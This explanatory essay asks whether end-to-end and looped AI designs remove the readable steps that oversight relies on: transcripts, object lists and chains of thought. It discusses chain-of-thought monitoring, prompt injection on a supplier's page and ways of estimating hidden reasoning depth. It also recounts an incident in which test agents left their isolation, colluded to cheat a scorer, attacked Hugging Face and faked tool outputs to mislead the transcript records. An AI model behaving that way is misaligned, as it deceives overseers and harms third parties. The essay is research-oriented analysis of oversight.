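# Do end-to-end AI systems remove the readable steps that oversight relied on?

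## Where readable steps occur in cascaded and end-to-end systems

Many AI systems are cascaded (or modular), meaning that they work in separate stages, each passing a defined output to the next. A telephone assistant, for example, may turn a caller's speech into text, compose a reply in text, and turn that reply back into speech. Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole, from raw input to final output, and its design does not require an intermediate result that a person could read. The *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) makes the same distinction among speech systems, according to whether one language model takes in and produces speech directly or relies on separate modules to do so.

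A readable step is an intermediate result that a person or a separate program can understand, such as a transcript, a list of the objects a car has detected, or a paragraph of written reasoning. A checkpoint is a point where someone can log, block or change a readable step before the system continues. (Here it does not mean a saved copy of a model, as it often does in machine learning.) Cascades tend to have many readable steps because their stages need an agreed format for passing on results, and engineers have usually chosen one they could read.

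### A spoken request

Suppose a customer phones a shop and asks to return an order for a refund. In a cascade, the sound goes first to a speech recogniser, which outputs a transcript. A language model then splits the transcript into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These numbers go through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them and passes the result to the next. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a prediction of the next token. The numbers computed along the way make up the model's internal state, which nobody can read by looking at it. The system adds the predicted token to the text and runs another pass, repeating this until the reply is complete. A speech synthesiser then speaks the reply.

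A filter could act on the transcript before the language model receives it, on any instruction the model sends to the shop's refund system, and on the reply before the synthesiser speaks it. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this "chained" design for support lines and for work that needs many approvals. The shop's application can store the transcript, run policy checks before the language model responds, call internal systems, and generate speech only once it has an approved answer.

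A speech-to-speech model takes in sound, converted into numbers, and produces sound, without any stage that has to write down what the customer said. Developers can usually still get a transcript, but from a separate system. The voice models behind OpenAI's Realtime interface, for example, take in audio directly, while a separate recogniser produces the input transcript. OpenAI warns that this transcript may diverge from the model's own interpretation. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the transcript of the customer's latest sentence can also arrive after the reply has begun, and developers should treat it as "a rough guide".

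Developers can still intervene at many points in an end-to-end system. In OpenAI's software, the developer's filters run on a transcript of the model's spoken reply, by default every 100 characters and once more at the end. Speaking usually takes longer than generating the transcript, so a filter can often cut off a bad sentence before the customer hears it. The developer can also require human approval before the model uses a tool, including the one that issues the refund. They can switch off automatic replies, so that the model waits while a program inspects the customer's words, and can delete or correct items in the conversation history. But an end-to-end system lacks the readable text from which a cascaded system generates its reply. If the separate recogniser writes "fifteen" where the voice model understood "fifty", a filter on the recogniser's transcript approves a different refund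 from the one the voice model is about to make.

### A driving decision

A modular driving system has a similar chain, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes module by module. Perception uses data from cameras and other sensors to detect and classify objects and estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning produces a trajectory for the car, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking. An engineer can display what each module passes to the next on a screen, as boxes around objects, predicted paths or the car's planned trajectory. A separate program can also check these outputs, for instance by rejecting any plan that crosses a pedestrian's predicted path.

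An end-to-end driving network replaces most of that chain. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point to version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network running from camera input to the car's controls. They write that Rivian's network stops one stage earlier, mapping raw sensor data to a trajectory.

A trajectory is still a readable step, since something has to carry it out and a checking program can test whether it leaves the road. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes waypoints, the positions a car aims to pass through, as easy to understand and useful for tracing the cause of a questionable decision. Raw steering commands offer much less to check. But a trajectory does not show why the network chose it, and a swerve around a cyclist may look the same as a swerve around a shadow. According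 to Nebot and Berrio Perez, NVIDIA addresses this by running a conventional rule-based stack beside the end-to-end network. A separate evaluator tracks confidence in real time and hands control to the rules when confidence drops. This gives the car a checkpoint, although the network's own intermediate results stay unread.

### An agent with tools

An agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by searching the web, running code or sending payments. Many agents now run on reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they act or answer. This text is called the chain of thought (CoT). An agent asked to pay an invoice might write a few lines about what information it needs, call a tool that opens the supplier's web page, read the page, write some more, and call the payment tool. Each tool call is a short piece of text naming the tool and its inputs.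 A filter could therefore act on the reasoning, the tool call, the tool's output and the final answer.

The reasoning can contain information that the other three do not. If an attacker has planted an instruction on the supplier's page, the record of actions contains little more than a transfer to an account number, but the chain of thought may include a sentence like one quoted in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025): "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The paper, a joint statement by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor as an automated system that reads this text and flags suspicious cases, which the operator can then block, replace with a safer action or review more closely. In March 2025, OpenAI gave a practical reason for using one: people cannot sensibly review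 more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer, but the accompanying reasoning may state outright that the code cheats.

The architecture of language models also gives a reason to expect useful information in the text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves only up the layers during a forward pass. A later pass can use internal states from earlier tokens, but each layer can access only what the layers below it computed, so a conclusion formed near the top can return to the bottom only as a written token. Korbak and colleagues infer that any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point. They add that people may not be able to understand the text, and that it may not contain all of the relevant reasoning.

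### Four uses of a readable step

People use readable steps for four purposes, each with different requirements for the system. Logging is the least demanding because the system writes the step to a file and carries on, and the record can arrive a second late without harm.

Blocking has stricter requirements than logging. The readable step must exist before the harm occurs, and the system must either wait for a verdict or run slowly enough for the verdict to arrive in time. A transcript that arrives after a voice model has started its reply can still be logged, but it can't be used to stop that reply from starting.

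Editing means changing the step and letting the system continue from the changed version. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026), a product announcement from the voice company ElevenLabs, gives the example of removing personal data. In a cascade, a program can delete a card number from the transcript before the language model receives it. In a speech-to-speech session, deleting the number from the side transcript doesn't remove it from the audio, which the model has already processed.

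The last use is investigating failures, and the best-known case comes from driving. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the system's recorded object labels and predicted paths. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. The label changed to "other" at 5.2 seconds and back to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, then alternated between the two for about a second. At 2.6 seconds the system labelled her a bicycle, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

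Whenever the perception stage changed an object's label, the prediction stage discarded the object's tracking history and then often treated the object as stationary. The system therefore kept losing its evidence that something was moving steadily towards the car's lane, and it detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Investigators could identify this fault because the label and the predicted path were separate, readable and time-stamped. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes.

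The same record shows that a log does little by itself. The system produced all of those labels while there was still time to brake, but no part of it treated the changing labels as a reason to slow down. The design relied on the human operator in an emergency, and she was looking at her phone. When the software finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms and did not alert her at the start of that second.

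### Three tests of whether a step helps

Oversight that relies on a readable step can fail in several ways. Three tests help to tell these failures apart: whether the step exists, whether a person or program can understand it, and whether the later computation depends on it, so that changing the step would change what the system does.

A speech-to-speech model that produces no transcript of its own doesn't meet the existence condition, because it has no step to read. The understanding condition would fail if a model came to use ordinary tokens with private meanings that no reader could decode, a possibility Korbak and colleagues raise. They think current models still mostly use words as people do, because they learned from human text. Dependence is the hardest of the three conditions to judge from outside, since a step with no influence on the result can look exactly like one that determines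 it.

In a cascade, the transcript passes the dependence test by construction, whether or not it is accurate, because the language model receives nothing else. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes a quiz question about a mountie in which the recogniser transcribed the word as "Amante". This removed the clue pointing to Canada, and the system answered New York instead of Toronto. The error was very easy to diagnose. Uber's object labels also passed the test, since changing a label changed the predicted path.

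Explanations added to a system from outside are a separate case. In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of commentary for end-to-end driving systems. One does not use the system's intermediate outputs, and the resulting text "merely justifies" what the car did. The other, which they favour, uses those outputs and so stays closer to what the network detected and planned. Even then, the network influences the text, and rewriting the text would not necessarily change how the car drives.

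A chain of thought falls somewhere between a transcript and a commentary, because the model can use its written reasoning but also still has the original question and may be able to solve the problem without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often this happens. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning (changing a 2 to a 7, say), deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue from there. On school mathematics problems, the altered step led Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases, and the model still reached the right answer in 94.5%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 40.9% of cases.

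A right answer does not always mean that the model ignored the change. On the harder tasks, Jia and Mu attribute about a fifth of the cases to self-correction, where the model points out the error and repairs it, so it has clearly used the altered text. How the AI judge sorted cases between ignoring and correcting depended heavily on its instructions. The distinction between following the error and not following it was reliable, with two human annotators agreeing on it in all 500 cases they checked. The pattern held on a second small model and was weaker on a third that had been through reasoning training. All three are far smaller than leading models, so the trend with difficulty is a safer conclusion to draw than the percentages.

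Two other experiments found that written reasoning does steer the outcome. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of models that navigate, kept the model's reasoning plausible and reversed only its conclusion about direction. Performance collapsed about as badly as when the experimenters substituted a fixed piece of reasoning, which suggests that the model was following the argument and not just copying the word "left". *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint at the start of the model's reasoning and left the question unchanged, so any change in the answer must come from the hint. A chain of thought can therefore pass the dependence test, but whether it does varies with the task and the model. Finding out requires an experiment, which is unnecessary for the transcript in a cascade.

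Dependence is also narrower than faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the output. An answer may depend on a written step and also on something the model never wrote down.

### Degrees of "end-to-end"

A driving system can be trained end to end and still produce intermediate output that people can read. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term "end-to-end" overloaded. In its narrowest sense, it means a network that goes straight from sensors to controls. Their own definition covers any system whose parts are trained together to serve the driving decision, whether or not those parts produce anything a person can inspect. They deliberately include systems such as UniAD, which organises detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the final plan.

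Commercial labels are no more reliable. ElevenLabs sells Eleven Realtime as a "Speech to Speech" model because audio goes in and audio comes out. Kim explains that it is a cascade "tuned end to end", and every step produces text, so a developer can tell a misheard word from a wrong decision. OpenAI combines the designs differently. Its *GPT-Live 1* model page describes a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time and delegates reasoning and tool use to a backend agent. OpenAI names GPT-5.5 as one model that can do the delegated work. The shop's customer would talk to a speech-to-speech model, while an ordinary agent could handle the refund.

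Some end-to-end networks seem to form a cascade internally. Billa studied models that take in audio and answer in text, and compared each with a cascade containing the same underlying language model. Ultravox agreed with its matching cascade almost perfectly when sorting news items by topic, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. When both got an item wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa then projected the internal states of Ultravox's middle layers onto the model's vocabulary and found words from the transcript. Erasing the text information from those states showed that the model needed it to do the task. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, matched its cascade much less closely, scoring 0.54 on judging sentiment, and Billa concludes that equivalence with a cascade is a matter of degree. Ultravox's hidden transcript passes the dependence test,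 but the shop's filter can't use it because the filter has no access to the model's middle layers.

Reasoning models are the clearest example of a single network that still produces readable steps, even though no interface between modules requires its chain of thought to be in English. Korbak and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, shapes this text much as it shapes internal states. It rewards the final answer, and the reasoning changes in whatever way helps to reach it. The text stays readable largely because the model first learned from human writing, and because a standard transformer can carry out long chains of dependent steps only by writing them out. Looped models can also carry out such chains internally, by running the same layers several times before producing each token.

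## The view that end-to-end designs remove checks oversight depends on

Many safety researchers see looped models, and end-to-end designs more generally, as a threat to the main way people now supervise AI systems. Their argument has four premises:

1. Monitors, whether people or programs, work largely from readable steps such as transcripts, object lists and written reasoning.
2. Current designs force much of the important work through those steps. A cascade does this through its interfaces, and a standard transformer does it on hard tasks, which it can't complete without writing things down.
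3. End-to-end designs lift that requirement, and so does latent reasoning, in which a model carries a multi-step computation in its internal numbers and never writes it as text.
4. Nothing equally good is ready to replace the lost steps.

If all four are true, switching to such designs takes away oversight that people have today, even if the new systems behave no worse. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak, lead author of the joint paper on the subject, calls the present situation lucky because models learn from human language and reason in it before they act. Ten years ago, researchers expected that agents would reason in "high dimensional vector spaces" and that people could judge them only by their behaviour.

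### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful evidence in a chain of thought. The first is that a transformer needs its written reasoning as working memory on hard enough tasks, because of the architectural limit described earlier. For example, an agent planning to break into a company's network might have to list the services it can reach, test one, and revise its plan when the test fails. The researchers expect many of the most severe harms to need this kind of planning, so a monitor would have reasoning to read in those cases.

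The other reason is propensity, the tendency of models to think aloud even when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues report that models often fail to keep a piece of information out of their reasoning when told to do so. But a model might override this tendency if it knows someone is reading, and a training penalty for long reasoning might teach it to skip important steps. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat propensity as a way to catch some misbehaviour. If a model could have done the harmful reasoning internally, a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

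A model whose architecture lets it run long computations internally would no longer need text as working memory. It might still think aloud because it learned from human writing, but the monitor would then rely on habit alone. Even without a new architecture, heavy reinforcement learning may cause the text to drift away from ordinary English, and rewarding reasoning that looks good may make it less honest. Korbak nevertheless calls a move away from transformers "probably most worrying".

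Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument, since they don't know how much of monitoring's success so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning. A model that writes "Let's hack" before cheating on a coding test may have been able to cheat without writing anything. If most of the useful evidence has come from models' propensity to write their reasoning down, removing the need to do so would change less at first than the four premises suggest. It is also unclear whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust agents with high-stakes work and an agent can delete a database with one command.

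### What the UK AI Security Institute found

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a broader assessment, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. They combined a literature review and their own analysis with interviews of 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities. They use "oversight" to cover auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards, and they identified more than twenty separate ways it could degrade.

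Their central judgement is that current oversight rests on "contingent properties" of AI systems, features that present systems happen to have and future ones may not. Readable reasoning is one, and text-based memory is another. Agents that keep notes now generally write them in words, so an investigator can read them. A future agent might store its memories as vectors (lists of numbers) or keep updating its own weights (the numbers set by training) between sessions. Either change could remove a readable record even if the agent's chain of thought stayed in plain English.

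One replacement for readable steps is to watch only a model's actions, which Taylor describes as the minimum for oversight, adequate when a harmful action is obviously harmful. Another is to examine the model's internal states. Methods for doing this range from simple detectors, which some developers have started to use in production, to experimental tools that are not ready for broad safety-critical use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reached a similar conclusion. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, other things being equal, to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning. The Forum accepts that tools for reading internal states might one day match or exceed chain-of-thought monitoring, but judges that they "do not yet meet this bar".

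The Institute's findings support the view only in part. Most of the evidence is expert judgement, and the Institute calls each individual pathway uncertain, though it is confident in the overall direction. Many of the pathways also have nothing to do with end-to-end design. For example, models that recognise a test and behave differently during it already undermine some audits. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will take over at all. But UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a post accompanying the report, is firm that if it does, one of the strongest current sources of oversight "disappears". The same post says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, so the warning is about losing something useful.

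### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face attack

The argument's best practical example is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some, usually those given an exercise that was impossible by mistake, discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used these messages to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

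OpenAI gave outside researchers six days on its premises to study what the agents had done. The evaluation non-profit METR produced the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with the safety group Redwood Research. It drew mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought.

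The chains of thought helped to explain why the agents joined the attack. In his 2026 summary of the findings, Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist and one of the three investigators, says the most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. He lists searching for the answers to their exercises among the less common reasons. METR also found agents that joined even though their reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. A log of network connections would have shown the break-in, but it would not have shown that these agents recognised it was outside their task.

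The record of actions was also less reliable than usual. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. They found a way to appear to run one command while running another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false tool outputs of this kind. The examples the investigators saw were small tests and easy to notice. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that included a pause, but the result came back at once and read "SPOOFTEST".

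*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes a later post in which Greenblatt argued that extensive latent reasoning would have made this much more dangerous. The agents could have planned an elaborate false record without leaving any trace of it in their reasoning. Greenblatt also wrote that a lack of chains of thought "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

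This is good evidence that readable reasoning helps people investigate an incident, but much weaker evidence that it prevents one, since the agents wrote down their intentions for days while the attack went ahead. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that many people think better monitoring of those chains of thought could have stopped the attack much sooner. OpenAI has since said in its technical report that guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe, and its plan of action includes more chain-of-thought monitoring.

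The message board was also a readable record, and the investigators could have reconstructed a good deal from it alone, but it depended on the agents communicating in text. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns about architectures that would let agents exchange internal states directly, as well as those that let each agent reason internally. Agents with both abilities could have left the investigators without either of their main sources.

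### Why a small amount of recurrence worries people

In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with recurrent depth, the looping technique described earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If his figure is right, Astra still has to write out long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's tests found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models, though the cause is disputed.

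Greenblatt's answer was that the figure might describe only the current setting of a "dial". A looped model could run a few loops per token today and many more tomorrow, perhaps after a small amount of extra training. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to see how much difference this would make. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can do without passing through a readable step. For a standard transformer, Redwood estimates it as roughly:

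number of layers × (4 × log₂ of the width + log₂ of the text length + 17)

The width is how many numbers the model holds for each token, the text length is in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A 60-layer model with a width of 8,192, reading 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Running the whole stack twice per token doubles that to 10,320, still below the maximum of 17,000 that Redwood gives for open-source models that reason in text. Running it 32 times would bring the depth to 165,120. A model that passed its internal state from one step to the next for 1,000 steps, without depending on written tokens in between, would reach more than five million.

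Developers could always have deepened a model by adding ordinary layers, but that makes training slower and more expensive, and the depth is then fixed. With loops, they can do most of the training at a low loop count and raise it later. Redwood Research notes that even doubling a model's depth through looping would equal years of the usual growth. Competitive pressure might then lead OpenAI or other developers to raise the loop count. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and others fear that Astra has started a race towards more recurrent models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* that this precedent alarmed several experts more than Astra's own reasoning did.

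It is unclear whether developers can usefully increase the number of loops that far. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a survey of published looped models, which its author had an AI model compile. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64. But the larger models in the survey use fewer. Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, uses two, which suggests that a small number of loops currently makes the best use of computing power. The author guesses that Astra uses three or four. Nobody outside the leading developers knows whether this holds for much bigger models.

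It is also unclear how much hidden depth would be dangerous. The essayist doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for a model to devise a robust way to fake its tool calls, but thinks ten or twenty times might be. These are guesses, and adding loops probably helps a model less than adding the same number of new layers. The scaling-up argument is therefore a reason to find out how far a given model's loop count can rise, which Pachocki's figure for present depth doesn't show.

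### The same argument for speech and driving

In speech and driving systems built from separate stages, the interfaces between stages require a readable step on easy tasks as well as hard ones. The language model in a cascaded phone assistant needs the transcript even when a request is simple. Removing the interface takes away more than looping does, because it removes the necessity of a readable step and a speech-to-speech model has no general propensity to write down what it heard.

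Engineers mainly stand to lose the ability to locate a fault. Suppose the shop's assistant refunds $50 when the customer asked for $15. In a cascade, an engineer can compare the recording with the transcript. If the transcript reads "fifty", the recogniser made the error; if it reads "fifteen", the error came later. The engineer can also correct the transcript by hand and rerun the remaining stages to see whether the refund comes out right. Investigators of the Uber crash used the recorded object labels in much the same way.

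If an end-to-end driving network produces no readable intermediate outputs, engineers can examine only the sensor data and the path the car took. If the car passes too close to a cyclist, training on more examples with cyclists might fix the problem without anyone learning whether the network missed the bicycle or misjudged its speed, or whether the same fault affects wheelchairs.

Speech recognisers are only partly comparable to agents because a recogniser doesn't try to hide its errors. Engineers can therefore recover some of the lost information by replaying a recording with one detail changed and checking the output. This is harder with an agent that can recognise a test and behave differently.

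## The view that readable steps were always a weak safeguard

Some researchers and engineers think end-to-end designs remove little protection, because readable steps never offered much. They argue that most of the computation in any neural network is unreadable, that readable steps discard information the system needs, and that errors in one stage of a multi-stage system carry into the next. Some who work on language models add that readable reasoning is a by-product of current training methods and won't last.

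### Unreadable computation in every network

A cascaded phone assistant produces a transcript that people can read, but they can't read how the speech recogniser, itself a neural network, turned the sound into words, or how the language model turned the transcript into a reply. On this view, an end-to-end design that removes the transcript joins two stretches of unreadable computation into a longer one of the same kind.

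An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon applied the point to language models in September 2026, during the dispute over Astra. Critics had accused OpenAI of introducing "neuralese", a nickname for latent reasoning. roon replied that "any circuit computation at all is neuralese", and that a single forward pass gets significantly better at it every few months.

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates how little of a model's internal state can reach the text. A token carries about 15 bits of information, while an internal state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each holds 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. These figures measure capacity, though, and much of what an internal state stores may be irrelevant to a monitor.

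Wang (2026) makes this case at length in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*. Writing out reasoning often improves a model's answers, and Wang separates three possible explanations: the text itself causes the improvement, the model's internal states cause it and the text only partly reports them, or the extra tokens give the model more computation, whatever they contain. Each explanation has some support in earlier research. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of written reasoning. In other experiments, researchers could tell from a model's internal states whether its answer would be right before it had written out the relevant reasoning.

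Wang then compared three groups of methods using equal compute: improving the written steps, intervening on internal states, and adding plain computation. The best group depended on the task, and when a task had a winner, it was the same for all three models tested.

| Task | Best method | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Internal states | 1.9 points |
| Questions that need several documents | Written steps | 2.3 points |
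| Harder mathematics that rewards search | Extra computation | 3.4 points |
| Writing code | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

In another test, Wang corrupted the written steps while preserving the internal state, then did the reverse. Preserving the internal state was better by 4.9 points on school mathematics, while preserving the written steps was better by 1.9 points on the document questions. The second result partly reflects the set-up, because Wang had arranged that task so that success depended on a written search plan. It also means that a designer can make written steps matter by requiring the system to use them to reach its answer.

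Wang presents the conclusion as a default assumption for researchers, not a verdict on every task. Wang also accepts Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument, that a chain of thought is easier to monitor when a harmful act requires complex step-by-step computation. The text can also help a monitor when the reasoning happens elsewhere. If an agent writes that it is paying an account because it is following instructions on a web page, that sentence is useful even if the model decided to pay before writing it.

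The amount of hidden computation also matters, since a model that does more computation per token can leave more of a plan unwritten. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but the risk of sliding from there to many loops seemed "super bad" to him.

The argument is even weaker for speech and driving, where people can intervene at the readable step. They lose that option when the step is removed, however much unreadable computation came before and after it.

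### What a transcript or an object list leaves out

An ordinary transcript records words and drops paralinguistic information, meaning whatever else speech carries, such as tone, emotion, accent and background sound. If the shop's customer says "Fine, keep the money" in a furious voice, the language model receives only four words that look like consent to cancel the refund. A filter that reads the transcript may approve the cancellation for the same reason, and it cannot detect that the caller sounds frightened or is repeating what someone else in the room tells them to say.

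Object lists have the same weakness. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a review of driving designs, Kapse (2026) explains that engineers decide in advance what each module passes on, so they may omit context that a later module needs. An object detector typically outputs only a box and a class label for each object.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe two scenes in which the perception stage reports similar free space ahead. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, where the car can reasonably use the space. The other is a city street just after lessons have ended, with a school on the right and a school bus waiting on the left. Children may step out from between parked cars, so even the legal speed may be too fast. The right decision also depends on whether it is a weekday or a holiday. A map of free space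 contains none of this context. Ullrich and colleagues think human drivers are still better at combining such details.

Engineers can respond by adding to the list. A perception module could report school buses, and a recogniser could label a sentence "angry". This helps only with things someone has thought to name, which is why the argument appeals to people who work on rare and unexpected situations.

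But an end-to-end network that receives all the information may still fail to use it. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), which itself proposes an end-to-end driving system, criticizes networks that go from camera images to a driving path without any language component. It argues that they have no principled way to base decisions on broad knowledge of the world. For example, the image may show a school bus, but the network may not have learned what a school bus implies at a given time of day.

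### Errors that pass from one stage to the next

A modular system can be easier to inspect and still be less safe. Kapse gives the example of a perception module that misclassifies a traffic light. The planner then plots a path for the wrong signal, and the car may crash even though the planner worked correctly.

Small error rates can add up along such a chain. If each of five stages handled 99% of situations correctly, the errors were independent, and no stage corrected an earlier one, the whole system would be right in 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of situations. Real modules correct some of one another's errors, so this figure is only an illustration.

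Training modules separately adds to the problem. Engineers may train a detector to find as many objects as possible, so that missing a distant parked van counts as heavily as missing a cyclist in the car's path. In an end-to-end system, training adjusts the early layers according to how well the car drives, so missing the cyclist counts more. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, credit end-to-end systems with a safety advantage partly for this reason. They describe a "safety-explainability trade-off", in which modular systems are easier to explain but may perform less safely overall.

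All of these driving papers concede that end-to-end designs lose something. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that modular systems are easier to trace and debug, and that the lack of explanations is holding back public trust and sales of end-to-end cars. Kapse accepts that the user of an end-to-end system can't trace the cause of a bad decision. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* acknowledges that networks without language offer no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning. Ullrich and colleagues add that fixed interfaces let engineers check one module and later replace it without rechecking the whole car, which matters to regulators.

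The evidence for greater safety is thinner than the evidence for lost interpretability. Atakishiyev and colleagues infer the safety advantage from how the networks learn, and Kapse lists the lack of standard benchmarks for a fair comparison as one of the field's unsolved problems. Some evidence also points against a fixed trade-off between safety and interpretability. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that training a network to learn more varied internal features made its decisions easier to interpret and notably reduced driving infractions in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

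The Uber crash supports both sides. An error in one module passed to the next, but investigators could trace it because the labels were readable. But modular designs may lose this advantage as they improve. Ullrich and colleagues observe that better driving requires prediction to influence perception, and planning to influence prediction. Once the modules depend on each other, every value passed between them can be within its permitted range while the car still behaves badly.

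### Whether to build safety on readable reasoning

During the Astra dispute, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made the best-known version of this argument about language models. He said the readability of chains of thought was too fragile to be an acceptable long-term backstop for safety. He thought protecting it had been worthwhile, but that developers shouldn't make it a principle that chains of thought must stay readable to people. He said strategies based on that principle were "definitely doomed" in the long run and urged broader efforts to make models understandable.

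Some of OpenAI's later research supports his forecast. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. No-CoT capability is what a model can do when it writes no reasoning before answering, and CoT controllability is how well it can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. Better initial training on text and some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase CoT controllability. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

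Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early if it is useful now and has no ready replacement. Achiam answered that, besides predicting failure, he considered it a serious strategic mistake to coordinate the whole field around something so brittle. Shavit disagreed that the method was unsound, because researchers have developed ways to measure how far people can rely on it, and OpenAI wrote much of that work.

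Shavit's reply is a strong argument against giving up readable reasoning today for a faster model, but it is less effective against Achiam's worry that safety plans will come to depend on such reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had already tried to guard against that dependence in 2025 by describing monitoring as imperfect and recommending it alongside other safety methods. Barez and colleagues were harsher the same month in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, which calls written reasoning "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability. Even if they are right, written reasoning can still reveal some bad behaviour.

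The brittleness may also not be permanent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, measured by how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't directly learning to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case through compression and in another through training that taught the model to obscure its reasoning from a monitor. These were test models built to have the problem, so the result doesn't show that the method would reverse a decline in a leading commercial model.

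Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, agrees with Achiam that the chain of thought is too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, but thinks it "insane" to abandon it before having something better. In *Red Alert* (2026), he calls monitoring a "slender thread" and objects to sacrificing it for what may be a small gain in performance.

roon, who agreed with Achiam, offered a candidate for the replacement. What developers must preserve, in roon's view, is the ability to monitor a model by any means, and the chain of thought is only the means that current training happens to provide. roon expected it to break in the future, though not yet, and predicted that within a year monitors based on a model's internal workings would be at least as good in every respect and better in some. roon added that this was not the position of OpenAI's alignment team.

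Greenblatt doubted that such tools would be strong enough within a year. He pointed out that they could also outperform chain-of-thought monitors because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value, which would not be good news. Nanda disagreed more bluntly with people who say that interpretability will make readable reasoning unnecessary, or that the reasoning is already useless. He called the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability" and said that losing it would be a major tragedy. His opinion carries some weight because he works on interpretability, the proposed replacement.

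### Factual questions that divide the two views

Much of the disagreement turns on questions that experiments or experience could settle:

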